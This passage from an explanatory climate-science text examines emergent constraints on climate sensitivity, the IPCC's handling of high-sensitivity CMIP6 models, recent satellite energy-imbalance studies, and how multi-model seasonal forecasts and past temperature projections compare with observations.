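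Williamson and Sansom repeated the regression, and their figures show where the published range comes from. (Daniel Williamson, a statistician, is not the Mark Williamson of the temperature studies.) The fitted line is ECS = 1.23 + 12.06Ψ, so the observed Ψ of 0.13 gives 2.8 K. The models scatter around the line by 0.59 K, and an error of 0.016 in the observed Ψ contributes another 0.19 K. With a small allowance for uncertainty in the fitted line, the standard deviation is about 0.64 K, which gives a 66% range of 2.8 ± 0.6 K. The IPCC's likely range at the time was 1.5 to 4.5 K, so the constraint cut the width of the range by more than half.

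### The objections of 2018

Three groups of critics replied in the same year. Two of them, led by Patrick Brown and Stephen Po-Chedley, showed that the 55-year window doesn't remove all of the response to volcanoes, greenhouse gases and other outside influences, so Ψ measured more than random fluctuations. Better ways of removing that response slightly weakened the relation. Po-Chedley's group also added the CMIP5 models that Cox's team had left out, which weakened it a little further.

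Cox's team accepted the point about forcing but argued that it helps their case, because more sensitive models react more strongly to the same volcanic eruption, which helps to rank them by sensitivity. Simulations with simple models tuned to imitate CMIP5 supported this. This is a reasonable defence of the correlation, but it partly gives up the original derivation, which assumed random forcing.

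The third group, led by Martin Rypdal, objected that one box is too simple. The deep ocean responds over centuries and the surface responds quickly, so no single τ can describe both. Williamson, Cox and Nijsse (2018), in *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints*, therefore repeated the derivation with a second box for the deep ocean, and also with heat diffusing continuously downwards. ECS is then no longer strictly proportional to Ψ, but it is nearly so for parameter values like those of the CMIP5 models, because the fast response, with a time scale of about four years, dominates Ψ.

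Another difficulty is that their approximate formula for two boxes makes Ψ proportional to 1/(λ + γ), where γ measures how readily heat passes into the deep ocean. The two example models from the first section have a λ of 1.3 and 0.8. If both have a γ of 0.7, their ECS values differ by 63%, but their Ψ values differ by only 33%, as do their transient responses. Year-to-year fluctuations therefore seem better suited to estimating warming over the coming decades than the eventual warming.

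### Why the relation weakened in CMIP6

The relation largely disappeared in the CMIP6 models. Mark Williamson, his two co-authors on the 2018 paper and Femke Nijsse investigated why. Using data from 1880 to 2005, they found that the correlation between Ψ and ECS was 0.66 across 15 CMIP5 models but 0.31 across 33 CMIP6 models.

In the theory, Ψ is proportional to σ_Q × ECS, so it can stand in for ECS only if σ_Q, the strength of the random pushes, doesn't vary with ECS. The correlation between σ_Q and ECS was close to zero in CMIP5 (−0.09) but −0.58 in CMIP6. The more sensitive CMIP6 models tended to have weaker random pushes, so their fluctuations were not much larger than those of less sensitive models.

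When the team divided Ψ by σ_Q, a strong relation with ECS returned in both generations. But nobody knows how to measure σ_Q for the real planet, so the relation can't be used to estimate the real ECS. The team also doesn't know why σ_Q became correlated with sensitivity. They suggest that cloud feedbacks acting within a year may affect σ_Q, since CMIP6 models differ more in their cloud feedbacks than earlier models did.

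The restored relation is also less impressive than it looks, because some of the correlation between Ψ/σ_Q and ECS comes from having λ on both sides. Williamson and colleagues calculated each model's σ_Q from the size of its fluctuations and its λ, and λ also determines ECS. The shared λ can't fully explain the change between generations, because the same calculation found no link between σ_Q and ECS in CMIP5. The team also built one-box imitations of all the models and gave them all the same σ_Q. The imitations reproduced the CMIP5 correlation well but gave a much higher correlation than the real one for CMIP6, as expected if differences in σ_Q weakened it.

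The correlation also depends on chance, because many models have several historical runs, each with its own sequence of warm and cold years. The team picked one run per model at random, 1,000 times. In CMIP5 the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.82, with 0.66 fairly typical. The lowest correlation would remove 1% of the spread and the highest 43%. In CMIP6 the average correlation was 0.18.

An ECS near 2.8 K may still be about right, since other evidence also points to roughly 3 K. But the relation between Ψ and ECS no longer gives much independent support for that estimate.

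### Chance correlations and new models

A climate model produces thousands of quantities, but an ensemble contains only a few dozen models. In 2014 Peter Caldwell and colleagues used statistical tests to show that searching so much output from so few models will turn up strong correlations with ECS by chance. Williamson and Sansom demonstrate the problem with a table of random numbers, as if 43 models had each produced 10,000 unrelated quantities. The strongest correlation between two of these quantities is usually between 0.7 and 0.85.

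The same problem arises when the target is fixed. If two quantities are unrelated, the probability that they correlate across 16 models as strongly as the 0.77 that Cox's team found is about 0.0005. Someone who tried 10,000 unrelated quantities would find about five correlations that strong. Cox's team derived Ψ from theory instead of searching for it, which protects well against this particular error.

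Four years later Caldwell's group checked whether published constraints work for the reasons originally proposed. They split each model's sensitivity into the contributions of separate feedbacks and asked whether the proposed mechanism could account for the correlation. According to Schlund and colleagues, they found only four of 19 constraints on ECS credible. Some of the other 15 failed, and some could not be tested in this way. Caldwell's group also tested five constraints from older ensembles on CMIP5, where only one still held.

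Schlund's team then ran the largest test of this kind, with 11 constraints that other researchers had published before any CMIP6 results existed. All but the one based on Ψ involve clouds, directly or indirectly. The table shows six of the 11. Its second column gives r², the share of the variance in ECS that the observable explains. The estimates are 66% ranges.

| Observable | r², CMIP5 / CMIP6 | ECS from CMIP5 | ECS from CMIP6 |
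|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern mid-latitudes | 38% / 18% | 3.74 ± 0.64 K | 4.21 ± 1.04 K |
| Mixing of air in the lower tropical atmosphere | 41% / 16% | 3.42 ± 0.65 K | 3.67 ± 1.06 K |
| Response of cloud reflectivity to sea temperature | 38% / 12% | 3.72 ± 0.59 K | 4.32 ± 1.07 K |
| Temperature variability, Ψ | 31% / 1% | 3.03 ± 0.73 K | 3.71 ± 1.09 K |
| Rainfall error in the southeast Pacific | 33% / under 1% | 3.87 ± 0.67 K | 3.84 ± 1.09 K |
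| Seasonal response of low cloud to sea temperature | 5% / 62% | 3.35 ± 0.74 K | 3.79 ± 0.67 K |

Eight of the 11 relations were statistically significant in CMIP5, but only three of those remained significant in CMIP6, where two others became significant. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant relation, not five, so some of the constraints contain information. From CMIP5 to CMIP6, the 66% ranges widened by 51% on average, and the best estimates rose by 12%.

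Unlike the others, the seasonal cloud constraint in the last row works far better in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. Schlund's team had data for 15 of the CMIP5 models used in the original study. They found an r² of 38% with these 15, but only 5% after adding 11 more CMIP5 models. Because the constraint's performance depends so much on which models are included, one good result is not enough to support it.

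Most of the widening comes from the greater spread of the models' sensitivities in CMIP6, rather than from weaker correlations. The sensitivities that Schlund and colleagues list have a standard deviation of 0.74 K in CMIP5 and 1.08 K in CMIP6, an increase of almost half. The ranges would have widened by about that much even if every correlation had kept its strength. By the √(1 − r²) rule, the 11 relations removed on average only 14% of the spread in CMIP5 and 7% in CMIP6. A normal curve with the spread of the raw CMIP6 ensemble has a 66% range of about ±1.03 K. Ten of the 11 constrained ranges are at least that wide, so in those cases the observation did practically nothing to narrow the range.

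Schlund's team offer a physical reason why relations weaken. In CMIP3 and CMIP5, the models' sensitivities differed mainly because of low clouds over the subtropical oceans, so observing those clouds helped constrain ECS. In CMIP6, some models have a high sensitivity partly because of clouds over the Southern Ocean. An observation off Peru may still show how fast the cloud there will thin, but it can't resolve a disagreement between models about clouds near Antarctica. The team conclude that such constraints are better understood as constraints on the observed process than on ECS.

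### How a shared simplification produces a tight relation

Even a strong relation with a sensible mechanism can mislead if all the models leave out the same thing. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, demonstrate this with two toy climates, one with a single ocean layer and one that adds a deep ocean. They ran 50 versions of each with different parameters. The forcing rose steadily for 140 years, until carbon dioxide had quadrupled, and then stayed constant for another 140.

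In the one-layer climate, λ predicted the warming almost perfectly at both year 140 and year 280. A variability measure similar to Ψ also predicted it very well. In the two-layer climate, λ was a weak predictor because the warming also depends on how much heat the deep ocean takes up. The variability measure in that climate had little or no correlation with the warming at year 280.

If a researcher had only the one-layer models, the points would lie close to the line only because none of the models had a deep ocean. The constraint would look excellent, since the fit would be close and the mechanism would make sense. But even a perfect measurement of the real λ would give a precise, wrong projection, and adding more one-layer models wouldn't correct it.

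Something similar has happened with a real climate model. The thousands of runs from volunteers' computers, described in the first section, all used one model with different parameters. In those runs, a team led by Claudio Piani found statistically solid relations between observable quantities and climate sensitivity. When researchers later used these relations to predict the sensitivities of CMIP models, the predictions were inaccurate. Strong relations are easy to find in such an ensemble because the same few parameters control both the observable and the sensitivity.

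Models with different names can share the same weakness. Many CMIP models, for example, use similar formulas for how fast warm soil releases carbon. An observation that appears to narrow the range of future carbon losses may then do little more than tune that formula. Sanderson and colleagues therefore regard an emergent relation as a possible warning that the models represent a process too uniformly.

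The warning doesn't apply equally to every constraint. The one based on mixing in the lower atmosphere assumes that models with stronger mixing dry out their low clouds faster as the air warms. CMIP5 models represent this layer in many different ways, so a single common formula is unlikely to explain the relation. But the constraint could still miss other kinds of cloud. When researchers varied the parameters of single models, mid-level or deep storm clouds sometimes caused most of the spread in sensitivity, and low-cloud mixing would be a poor guide to those. Constraints that extrapolate a single quantity, such as from past to future warming, depend less on how the models produce it, provided the trend continues in the same way.

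### Adding a term for the gap

The usual calculation treats the real climate as one more point scattered around the models' line. Williamson and Sansom propose a separate line for the real climate. Its slope is probably near the models' slope, but it may differ because of processes that the models lack or misrepresent. The extra uncertainty from this possible difference plays the same role for the line as the discrepancy U did for the average of the models. Setting it to zero gives the usual method.

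To help a researcher decide how large the extra uncertainty should be, Williamson and Sansom ask her to imagine the line in future generations of ever better models. She then judges how confident she is that the slope would still have the same sign. They convert her answer into a probability that the real slope is zero or has the opposite sign. For Cox's constraint, the regression gives a slope of 12.06 with a standard error of 2.62. If she is 66% confident, that probability is 17%, and the standard error has to rise to about 12.6.

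| Confidence in the relation | Chance of a zero or reversed slope | 66% range for ECS | 90% range for ECS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (99%) | 0.5% | 2.2–3.4 K | 1.6–4.0 K |
| Very likely (90%) | 5% | 2.1–3.5 K | 1.4–4.3 K |
| Likely (66%) | 17% | 1.8–3.8 K | 0.8–4.8 K |
| Coin flip (50%) | 25% | 1.6–4.1 K | 0.3–5.3 K |

Modest doubt barely changes the 66% range. Stronger doubt mostly affects the tails, which matter to anyone planning for very high warming. The middle of the range stays at about 2.8 K either way, because the observation and the line fitted to the models still determine it. Williamson and Sansom advise against using the method at all for a relation found by searching through model output, because a low confidence level would widen the range but still centre it on an estimate that has no basis.

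The imagined comparison with newer models has since been made for one generation, CMIP6. A researcher who was virtually certain of the relation in 2018 would have given nearly the same range as Cox's team. The weak correlation in CMIP6 suggests that one of the lower rows would have been the better choice.

Constraints also contradict one another. In Williamson and Sansom's calculations with CMIP5 models, the usual method gives a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 K from Ψ and 3.6 to 5.0 K from mixing in the lower atmosphere. These ranges don't overlap, so they can't both be accurate accounts of the uncertainty in the same number. (Schlund's team, who used a larger set of CMIP5 models, got 2.8 to 4.1 K from the mixing constraint.) Williamson and Sansom warn against favouring the values where several published ranges overlap, because each range depends on its own assumption about how reality relates to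 the models. If the calculation allows for a large enough gap between models and reality, the 66% ranges widen to 1.8 to 3.8 K from Ψ and 2.6 to 6.0 K from mixing, and they overlap.

### When to trust a constraint

A constraint is trustworthy only if researchers can test its mechanism without the ensemble, it holds in models its authors had not seen, and it constrains a quantity close to the observed process. The snow constraint meets all three conditions. Researchers can measure in the field how much sunlight snow and bare ground reflect, the relation has held in two later generations of models, and the observed and projected quantities are practically the same feedback on different time scales.

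Some evidence suggests that the mechanism matters. Sanderson and colleagues name three constraints on ECS that Caldwell's group had judged plausible, based on cloud reflectivity, mixing and the seasonal response of low cloud. All three were among the five that were significant in CMIP6. A testable theory also makes it easier to learn why a constraint failed. The constraint based on Ψ had explicit assumptions, so the group that proposed it could find out which one had broken down, which would be hard to do for a correlation without a theory.

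A relation that also holds in newer models is less likely to be due to chance. It could still result from a shared simplification, since newer models often inherit code from older ones and a simplification can survive several generations. The snow relation could be wrong if every model left out the same effect on long-term snow cover, but such an error is less likely because the observed process and the projected one are so alike.

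A constraint on a close target may reduce only a small part of the overall uncertainty. For example, constraining the snow feedback can narrow projections for northern land, where the feedback causes a significant part of the differences between models, but it leaves most of the uncertainty in global sensitivity. Sanderson and colleagues see promise in constraining the feedback from each type of cloud separately and then adding the feedbacks together. The total would still include any unconstrained feedbacks, but researchers could see which ones they were and how much uncertainty each contributed.

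## What did assessors do when many models warmed more than other evidence allowed?

In 2020 Mark Zelinka and colleagues reported that equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 K across 27 CMIP6 models, a wider range than the 2.1 to 4.7 K in CMIP5. Ten of the 27 models were above 4.5 K, then the top of the IPCC's likely range. The IPCC was already preparing its 2021 report and had to decide how much to trust these models.

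Zelinka's group traced most of the increase to low clouds outside the tropics. Clouds over the Southern Ocean probably explain part of it. In many older models these clouds contained too much ice. As the air warmed, the ice gave way to droplets, which reflect more sunlight, and this slowed the warming. Many newer models start with more droplets, which is closer to what satellites observe, so they have less ice to convert and this effect slows their warming less. If this explanation is right, assessors could not dismiss the hot models as simply worse, because some were hot partly because their makers had corrected an error.

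A small change in feedback, lowering λ from 0.83 to 0.70 W/m² per degree, is enough to raise the ECS from 4.7 to 5.6 K.

### Three lines of evidence

Also in 2020, Steven Sherwood and colleagues published an assessment of climate sensitivity that did not count models' ECS values. They used three kinds of evidence:

- For process evidence, they estimated each feedback separately, from satellite data, detailed cloud simulations and theory as well as from climate models, and added the feedbacks up to get λ.
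- The historical record gives the warming since the nineteenth century, the forcing that caused it and the heat that the ocean has taken up.
- Past climates include the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago. The ice age weighs mainly against high values, because a very sensitive planet would have cooled more than the geological evidence indicates.

They combined these with Bayes' rule. For a sensitivity S and three bodies of evidence E₁, E₂ and E₃,

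p(S | E₁, E₂, E₃) ∝ p(S) × p(E₁ | S) × p(E₂ | S) × p(E₃ | S)

Each factor after p(S) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the sensitivity were S. A value of S that fits two lines of evidence well and the third badly gets a low probability. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the errors in the three lines are independent, which, as with the models, can't be assumed.

Suppose each line of evidence puts λ at 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.45. One line alone gives a 66% range for ECS of 2.3 to 4.5 K. Three lines with independent errors narrow the range to 2.5 to 3.7 K. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the value used earlier for models, the range is 2.4 to 4.0 K. Errors in ice core and satellite evidence are probably less correlated than errors in two climate models, but they are not fully independent, because climate models help to interpret all three kinds of evidence.

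Sherwood's group estimated a 66% range for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of 2.6 to 3.9 K, which stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 K when they varied their assumptions. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3 K, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 K and a very likely range of 2 to 5 K. It no longer treated the models' ECS values as a direct line of evidence.

But the outside evidence does not all agree. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of the late Miocene, several million years ago, whose results fit an ECS of around 4 K. It also cites an estimate of about 2.2 K, inferred from the cooling effect of airborne particles.

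### Warming since the 1970s

The observed warming bears more directly on the transient climate response (TCR) than on ECS. If the forcing has grown by ΔF while the planet warmed by ΔT, then roughly

TCR = ΔT × F/ΔF

Warming of 0.9 K and a forcing increase of 2.0 W/m² give a TCR of about 1.8 K. Researchers start the calculation in the 1970s or early 1980s because aerosols make it unreliable for earlier decades. These airborne particles cool the planet by an uncertain amount, so a sensitive model with strong aerosol cooling can reproduce the same twentieth-century warming as an insensitive model with weak aerosol cooling. Since about 1975, greenhouse gases have dominated the growth in forcing.

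In 2020 two groups, led by Katarzyna Tokarska and Femke Nijsse, used this relation as an emergent constraint. Boardman and colleagues list the results as 1.71 K (likely range 1.38 to 2.04 K) for Tokarska's group and 1.68 K (likely range 1.29 to 2.05 K) for Nijsse's. Many of the hottest CMIP6 models lie well above both ranges.

The relation between a model's recent warming and its transient climate response (TCR) is real but loose, so a model can match the recent past and still have a high TCR. In the data that Boardman and colleagues tabulate for 31 CMIP6 models, four models warmed by almost the same amount between the late 1970s and the past decade, 0.83 to 0.85 K, but their TCR values are 1.33, 2.14, 2.30 and 2.48 K.

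The IPCC then replaced the raw ensemble in its projections of global temperature. It combined projections constrained by observed warming with projections from a simple energy-balance model calibrated to the assessed ECS and TCR. That model is essentially N = F − λT with a second ocean layer. The table shows the effect on projected warming around 2090 relative to 1850–1900, with 5–95% ranges in brackets. The last column gives a later estimate by Boardman's team, based on observed warming up to 2024.

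| Emissions | Raw CMIP6 | IPCC 2021 | Boardman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0 °C (1.3–2.8) | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.4) | 1.7 °C (1.1–2.3) |
| Intermediate | 2.9 °C (2.1–4.0) | 2.7 °C (2.1–3.5) | 2.7 °C (1.8–3.5) |
| High | 3.9 °C (2.8–5.5) | 3.6 °C (2.8–4.6) | 3.7 °C (2.6–4.7) |
| Very high | 4.8 °C (3.6–6.5) | 4.4 °C (3.3–5.7) | 4.2 °C (3.0–5.5) |

The IPCC's correction mostly lowered the upper end of the projected warming range. Under high emissions, the upper end fell by 0.9 °C and the lower end didn't change.

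### What users lose when they drop the hot models

The IPCC's decision covered global temperature but did not supply corrected maps of rainfall or heatwaves, and researchers who study those still download the raw model output. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned in *Nature* that many researchers were averaging all the CMIP6 models and so reporting faster warming than the IPCC considered likely. They advised organising results by warming level where possible. For example, a researcher can take each model's rainfall map from the years when that model is 2 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, whether it gets there in 2040 or 2060. This method allows researchers to keep the hot models. For questions that depend on dates, Hausfather's group suggested keeping only models with a TCR in the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 K.

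This screen removes eight hot models and two cool ones from Boardman's 31. Which models pass depends on the measure used. CESM2 has one of the highest ECS values in CMIP6, but its TCR is 2.06 K, so it passes.

By the IPCC's assessment, there is roughly a one in six chance that the real TCR lies above this 66% range. A flood planner who keeps only the models that pass the screen has no simulation of that case, which may matter most for the height of a sea wall. The IPCC kept the hot models to describe unlikely futures with high warming.

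A model's TCR is also a poor guide to its quality in other respects. Lucile Ricard and Athanasios Nenes of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, grouped CMIP6 models by how they simulate sea surface temperature. According to SciTechDaily's *Could Climate Change Be Worse Than We Thought?*, about a third did poorly, another third did well and were not especially sensitive, and the remaining third did well and were highly sensitive. Ricard and Nenes argue that planners should take that last group seriously. Their result gives this argument only limited support, because skill at simulating the present climate is weak evidence of skill at projecting future warming. But discarding the hot models would also discard some good simulations of today's oceans.

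Warming levels avoid much of this loss, but they don't suit every variable. Ice sheets and the deep ocean respond to both the size and the duration of warming, so a model that reaches 2 °C twenty years earlier than another will have less sea level rise at 2 °C.

### The satellites point the other way

Since the early 2000s, NASA's CERES satellite instruments have measured how much sunlight the planet absorbs and how much heat it radiates to space. The difference is the energy imbalance N. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* gives an average of 0.79 W/m² for 2006–18 and 1.12 W/m² for 2013–25. According to Eos's summary of their 2025 paper, Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues found that the imbalance had become almost double what climate models predicted.

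The trend in N alone isn't enough to determine a model's sensitivity. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared models in 2025 and found that future warming was related to the trends in N's two parts, absorbed sunlight and emitted heat, but not to the trend in N itself. A highly sensitive model warms quickly and loses cloud and ice, so it absorbs much more sunlight. Because it is warmer, it also radiates more heat. In a less sensitive model both changes are smaller. For example, one model might gain 1.2 W/m² of sunlight per decade and lose 0.7 in extra heat while another gains 0.6 and loses 0.1, giving both a net trend of 0.5. The observed trends in the two parts resemble those in the more sensitive models. CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025) reports as its main finding that models with low warming do not match the satellite observations.

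Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used this to constrain TCR in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*. The study was published in *Earth's Future* in August, but the figures here are from the March preprint.

The team fitted a line through the models' trends in absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat for 2001–2024 and recorded where on the line each model lay. That position had a correlation of 0.73 with TCR, compared with 0.87 for the usual constraint from surface temperature. They also tried to remove natural fluctuations from both. They trained a statistical model on climate simulations to estimate, from each year's temperature map, how much of that year's global value was internal variability, then subtracted the estimate.

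| Observed trend | Best estimate of TCR | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1981–2024, unfiltered | 1.7 K | 1.2–2.2 K |
| Temperature 1981–2024, filtered | 1.8 K | up to 2.3 K |
| Temperature 2001–2024, filtered | 2.0 K | up to 2.6 K |
| Energy imbalance 2001–2024, unfiltered | 2.4 K | 1.8–3.0 K |

Gyuleva and colleagues propose a 90% range for TCR of 1.9 to 2.6 K, based on where the temperature and imbalance ranges overlap, compared with the IPCC's 1.2 to 2.4 K. They also estimate that earlier constraints based on trends ending in 2014 were about 0.3 K too low, partly because the Pacific was in a cool phase.

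### Two studies of the same warm years

The years 2023 and 2024 were the warmest on record, and 2024 was the first with warming above 1.5 °C. In June 2026, Boardman's team asked whether this should raise the estimate of TCR. They repeated Nijsse's method with 11-year averages and five more years of data. Their estimate rose from 1.76 to 1.81 K, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 K, and they concluded that the record warmth does not justify revising the likely ranges upward. A 5-year average, which smooths out the two hot years less, gave much the same answer.

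Revisions to the temperature record changed the estimate more than the additional years of data did. For the same period, 1975–2019, Boardman's team estimated 1.76 K, compared with 1.68 K from Nijsse's team. Boardman's team attributes the difference mainly to corrected temperature datasets.

The two 2026 studies agree almost exactly on the long temperature trend, at 1.8 K, but they disagree about whether to trust the satellite evidence and whether the faster warming since 2001 is a lasting change or partly natural variability. Gyuleva's team can't exclude natural variability as the cause of the difference between the two periods. They say a statistically conservative choice would be the longer trend's upper bound, 2.3 K, but they chose 2.6 K because they had no evidence to rule it out.

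The result depends a good deal on the start year of the temperature trend. As a rough check, one can treat the imbalance and temperature estimates as independent normal distributions and average them, weighted by precision. With the temperature trend since 2001, the 90% range is about 1.8 to 2.6 K, close to the published one. With the trend since 1981, it is about 1.7 to 2.4 K, which still excludes the lowest part of the IPCC's range but has the same upper end.

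It is also doubtful that the two regressions are independent, since they use the same models. Over the mismatched periods, no model reproduced both observed trends within the bounds of natural variability, and when the team used 2001–2024 for both, only one model family did. Williamson and Sansom's warning against trusting the overlap of several constraints seems to apply here. If nearly every model misrepresents the link between temperature and imbalance, the true value may lie outside the overlap of the two ranges.

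Press reports went further than the study. Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, writes that the discarded models "were right". The 25% is the increase from the IPCC's best estimate of 1.8 K to a new one of 2.25 K. But the new range of 1.9 to 2.6 K does not vindicate the hottest models. Among Boardman's 31 models, the IPCC's 90% range excludes the six hottest and none of the cool ones. The new range still excludes four of those six, as well as 14 cool models, including GFDL-ESM4, which Brunner's team had weighted most heavily.

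Douville (2026), in *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization Based on Observations of Earth*, used the imbalance together with surface temperature. The study found that even with low emissions, the planet's rate of heat gain is very unlikely to start falling before the early 2040s, over ten years later than in the raw projections.

### Aerosols, natural swings and a short record

The most serious rival explanation for the satellite trend is cleaner air. Aerosols reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, so when pollution falls the planet absorbs more sunlight, whatever its climate sensitivity. A larger fall in aerosols also means a larger increase in forcing in the TCR formula above. If forcing grew by 2.4 W/m² instead of 2.0, the same 0.9 K of warming implies a TCR of only 1.5 K. Gyuleva's team checked that global forcing in the simulations had not drifted from real-world estimates after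 2014, but they could not rule out regional differences in aerosols. The models may also respond wrongly even when their aerosol levels are correct. Seiji Yukimoto, who led another comparison with the satellites, told Live Science (*Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show*) that the models may misrepresent how clouds respond to changes in aerosols.

The models do better in other comparisons. Wu (2025) found that the average imbalance in historical simulations agrees with observations within the uncertainties, and that models with a weak response to aerosols fit better than those with a strong one. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity* (*Earth System Dynamics*, 2026) reports that models with moderate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of the imbalance. A model can get the size of the imbalance right and its trend wrong, or the reverse, so which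 models look best depends on which of the two is tested.

The pattern of ocean warming complicates both kinds of constraint. In recent decades the eastern Pacific cooled, while most models simulated warming there. Cool water in that region favours low cloud, which holds down global temperature. If the cooling was a natural swing, past warming understates climate sensitivity, and filtering can partly correct for this. If the models share an error in the pattern, a constraint built from them may be invalid, and a filter trained on the same models can't be relied on to fix it.

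The short satellite record is a smaller problem than it seems. Gyuleva's team found that trends in absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat differ far more between models than between runs of one model, so chance contributes little to the uncertainty and a longer record would not help much. This assumes the models have about the right amount of natural variability. Gyuleva calls the satellite evidence the weakest part of the work, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s worst-case climate scenario now more likely, say scientists*, but she got the same result using only outgoing heat, which models simulate better than absorbed sunlight. Drew Shindell of Duke University told Aris that the filtering was valuable but that he was not yet convinced the radiation trends are a good yardstick.

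### A ruling that others can reopen

I still think the IPCC was right in 2021 to override the ensemble's raw range. That range had widened because of which models centres happened to submit, while the evidence from past climates and the historical record had not changed in that direction. But only some of the evidence the IPCC used to override it came from outside the ensemble. The warming-trend constraints take their slope from the models, so they include the models' shared errors.

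The IPCC also published the raw and assessed projections side by side, and the hot models stayed in the archive, so Gyuleva's team could test them against satellite data that assessors had barely used. A user who deletes a model because of one assessment should at least record the evidence against it, since that evidence can change, as the temperature datasets did.

Some tests that could settle the dispute are coming. CMIP7 models use updated aerosol data, which should show whether outdated inputs caused part of the mismatch, and each further year makes the recent temperature trend less dependent on chance. The satellite record is less secure, because four satellites now carry the CERES instruments and IFLScience reports that their successor, the Libera mission, due in 2027, will have only one satellite.

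## How have ensemble projections compared with what then happened?

Nobody can yet check a projection for 2090, but some model results can already be compared with what happened. Models have done well at seasonal forecasts, which can be checked within months, and at projections of global temperature from the 1970s onwards. They have done much less well at simulating regional trends since about 1980.

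### Seasonal forecasts

DEMETER, a European project, thoroughly tested the idea of combining models. Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer (2005) describe the benefits in *The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting*. Seven models, each with an atmosphere and an ocean, made retrospective six-month forecasts from observed conditions on the first of February, May, August and November of every year from 1980 to 2001. For each date, each model ran nine times from slightly different initial states, and the combined forecast weighted all 63 runs equally.

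One measure was the correlation between forecast and observed sea temperatures in the part of the Pacific where El Niño develops. A single model scored about 10% lower than the pool on average, but the best model for each combination of season and lead time was at most 8% lower, and occasionally a model beat the pool. Choosing one model to replace the pool would be hard, though, because the best model kept changing. Over eight combinations, six of the seven models came first or joint first at least once, and a model that came first in two came last in another. The model that came first most often scored 30% below the pool in one combination.

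Probability forecasts gained more. The Brier skill score compares a forecast's Brier score with the score from always forecasting the event's long-run frequency. A perfect forecast gets 1, and one no better than the long-run frequency gets 0. The table gives scores for forecasts of whether summer temperatures in the tropics would be above average.

| Forecast | Period | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|
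| Seven single models, 9 runs each | 1980–2001 | −0.06 to 0.10 |
| All seven pooled, 63 runs | 1980–2001 | 0.20 |
| One model, 54 runs | 1987–1999 | 0.17 |
| Seven models mixed, 54 runs | 1987–1999 | 0.22 |

The last two rows separate the benefit of using different models from the benefit of more runs. A larger ensemble from one model does quite well, but a mixed ensemble of the same size does better. For tropical rainfall, every mix of three models beat a single model with the same number of runs, and the gain seemed to level off at about six models.

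### How a pool can beat its best member

Pooled forecasts can beat the best single model, which is surprising because averaging good forecasts with worse ones should give something in between. In 2008 Weigel and two colleagues used artificial forecasts to show that pooling has this advantage only when the individual models are overconfident, meaning they give probabilities too close to 0 or 100%. All seven DEMETER models were overconfident in the tropical example above.

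Suppose model A predicts the right outcome 70% of the time and model B 60% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and each always gives its prediction a probability of 100%. Their Brier scores are then 0.30 and 0.40, where lower is better. Averaging their probabilities gives a pooled forecast of 100% when they agree and 50% when they disagree. They are both wrong 12% of the time, when the pooled forecast scores 1, and they disagree 46% of the time, when it scores 0.25. Its overall score is 0.235, better than A's.

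Suppose instead that A forecasts 70%, without overconfidence, and B forecasts 60%. A's score improves to 0.210, and the pool's is 0.213. The pool no longer beats its best member because averaging has no overconfidence left to remove.

The gain also depends on the models failing on different occasions. If the two overconfident models share as many mistakes as possible, so that B is wrong whenever A is, the pool scores 0.325, which is worse than A alone. DEMETER also had cases where the models failed together. In one, the sea surface at one location was more than 1 K colder than normal, and none of the 63 runs had predicted it.

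Seasonal forecasts can be checked against new outcomes several times a year, which can reveal recurring faults. Katzenberger and colleagues describe an El Niño forecast that stood out from those of other models, which led researchers to a previously unknown defect in the observation-based data behind it. But seasonal forecasts mostly test how well a model predicts the coming months from the current state of the ocean and atmosphere, and are a much less direct test of its response to decades of rising carbon dioxide.

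### Global temperature

In 2020, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested that response in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They collected 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001 and compared each with observations from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They called a projection consistent if the 95% interval for the difference between projected and observed trends included zero.

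Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming, four projected too much warming and three too little. However, modellers can't be expected to know how much carbon dioxide people will emit. According to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, some early papers assumed carbon dioxide would reach 450 parts per million by 2020, which would make a projection inaccurate even if its physics were perfect.

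To separate the two, Hausfather's team applied the TCR formula from the previous section to each projection and to the observations, using 3.7 W/m² as the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. They called the result the implied TCR.

Suppose a model projected 0.9 K of warming from a forcing increase of 1.8 W/m², but forcing grew by only 1.2 W/m² and the world warmed by 0.6 K. The projected warming was 50% too high, yet both pairs of figures give an implied TCR of 1.85 K, so the model warmed by the right amount for a given forcing. By implied TCR, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

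The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen's group at NASA published in 1988. It overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing. Adjusting for that leaves an excess of roughly 21% (1.54/1.27) from the model itself, which is within the uncertainties. The gap between projected and observed warming has since narrowed. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives trends since 1984 of 0.29 °C per decade for this scenario and 0.23 °C for the observations.

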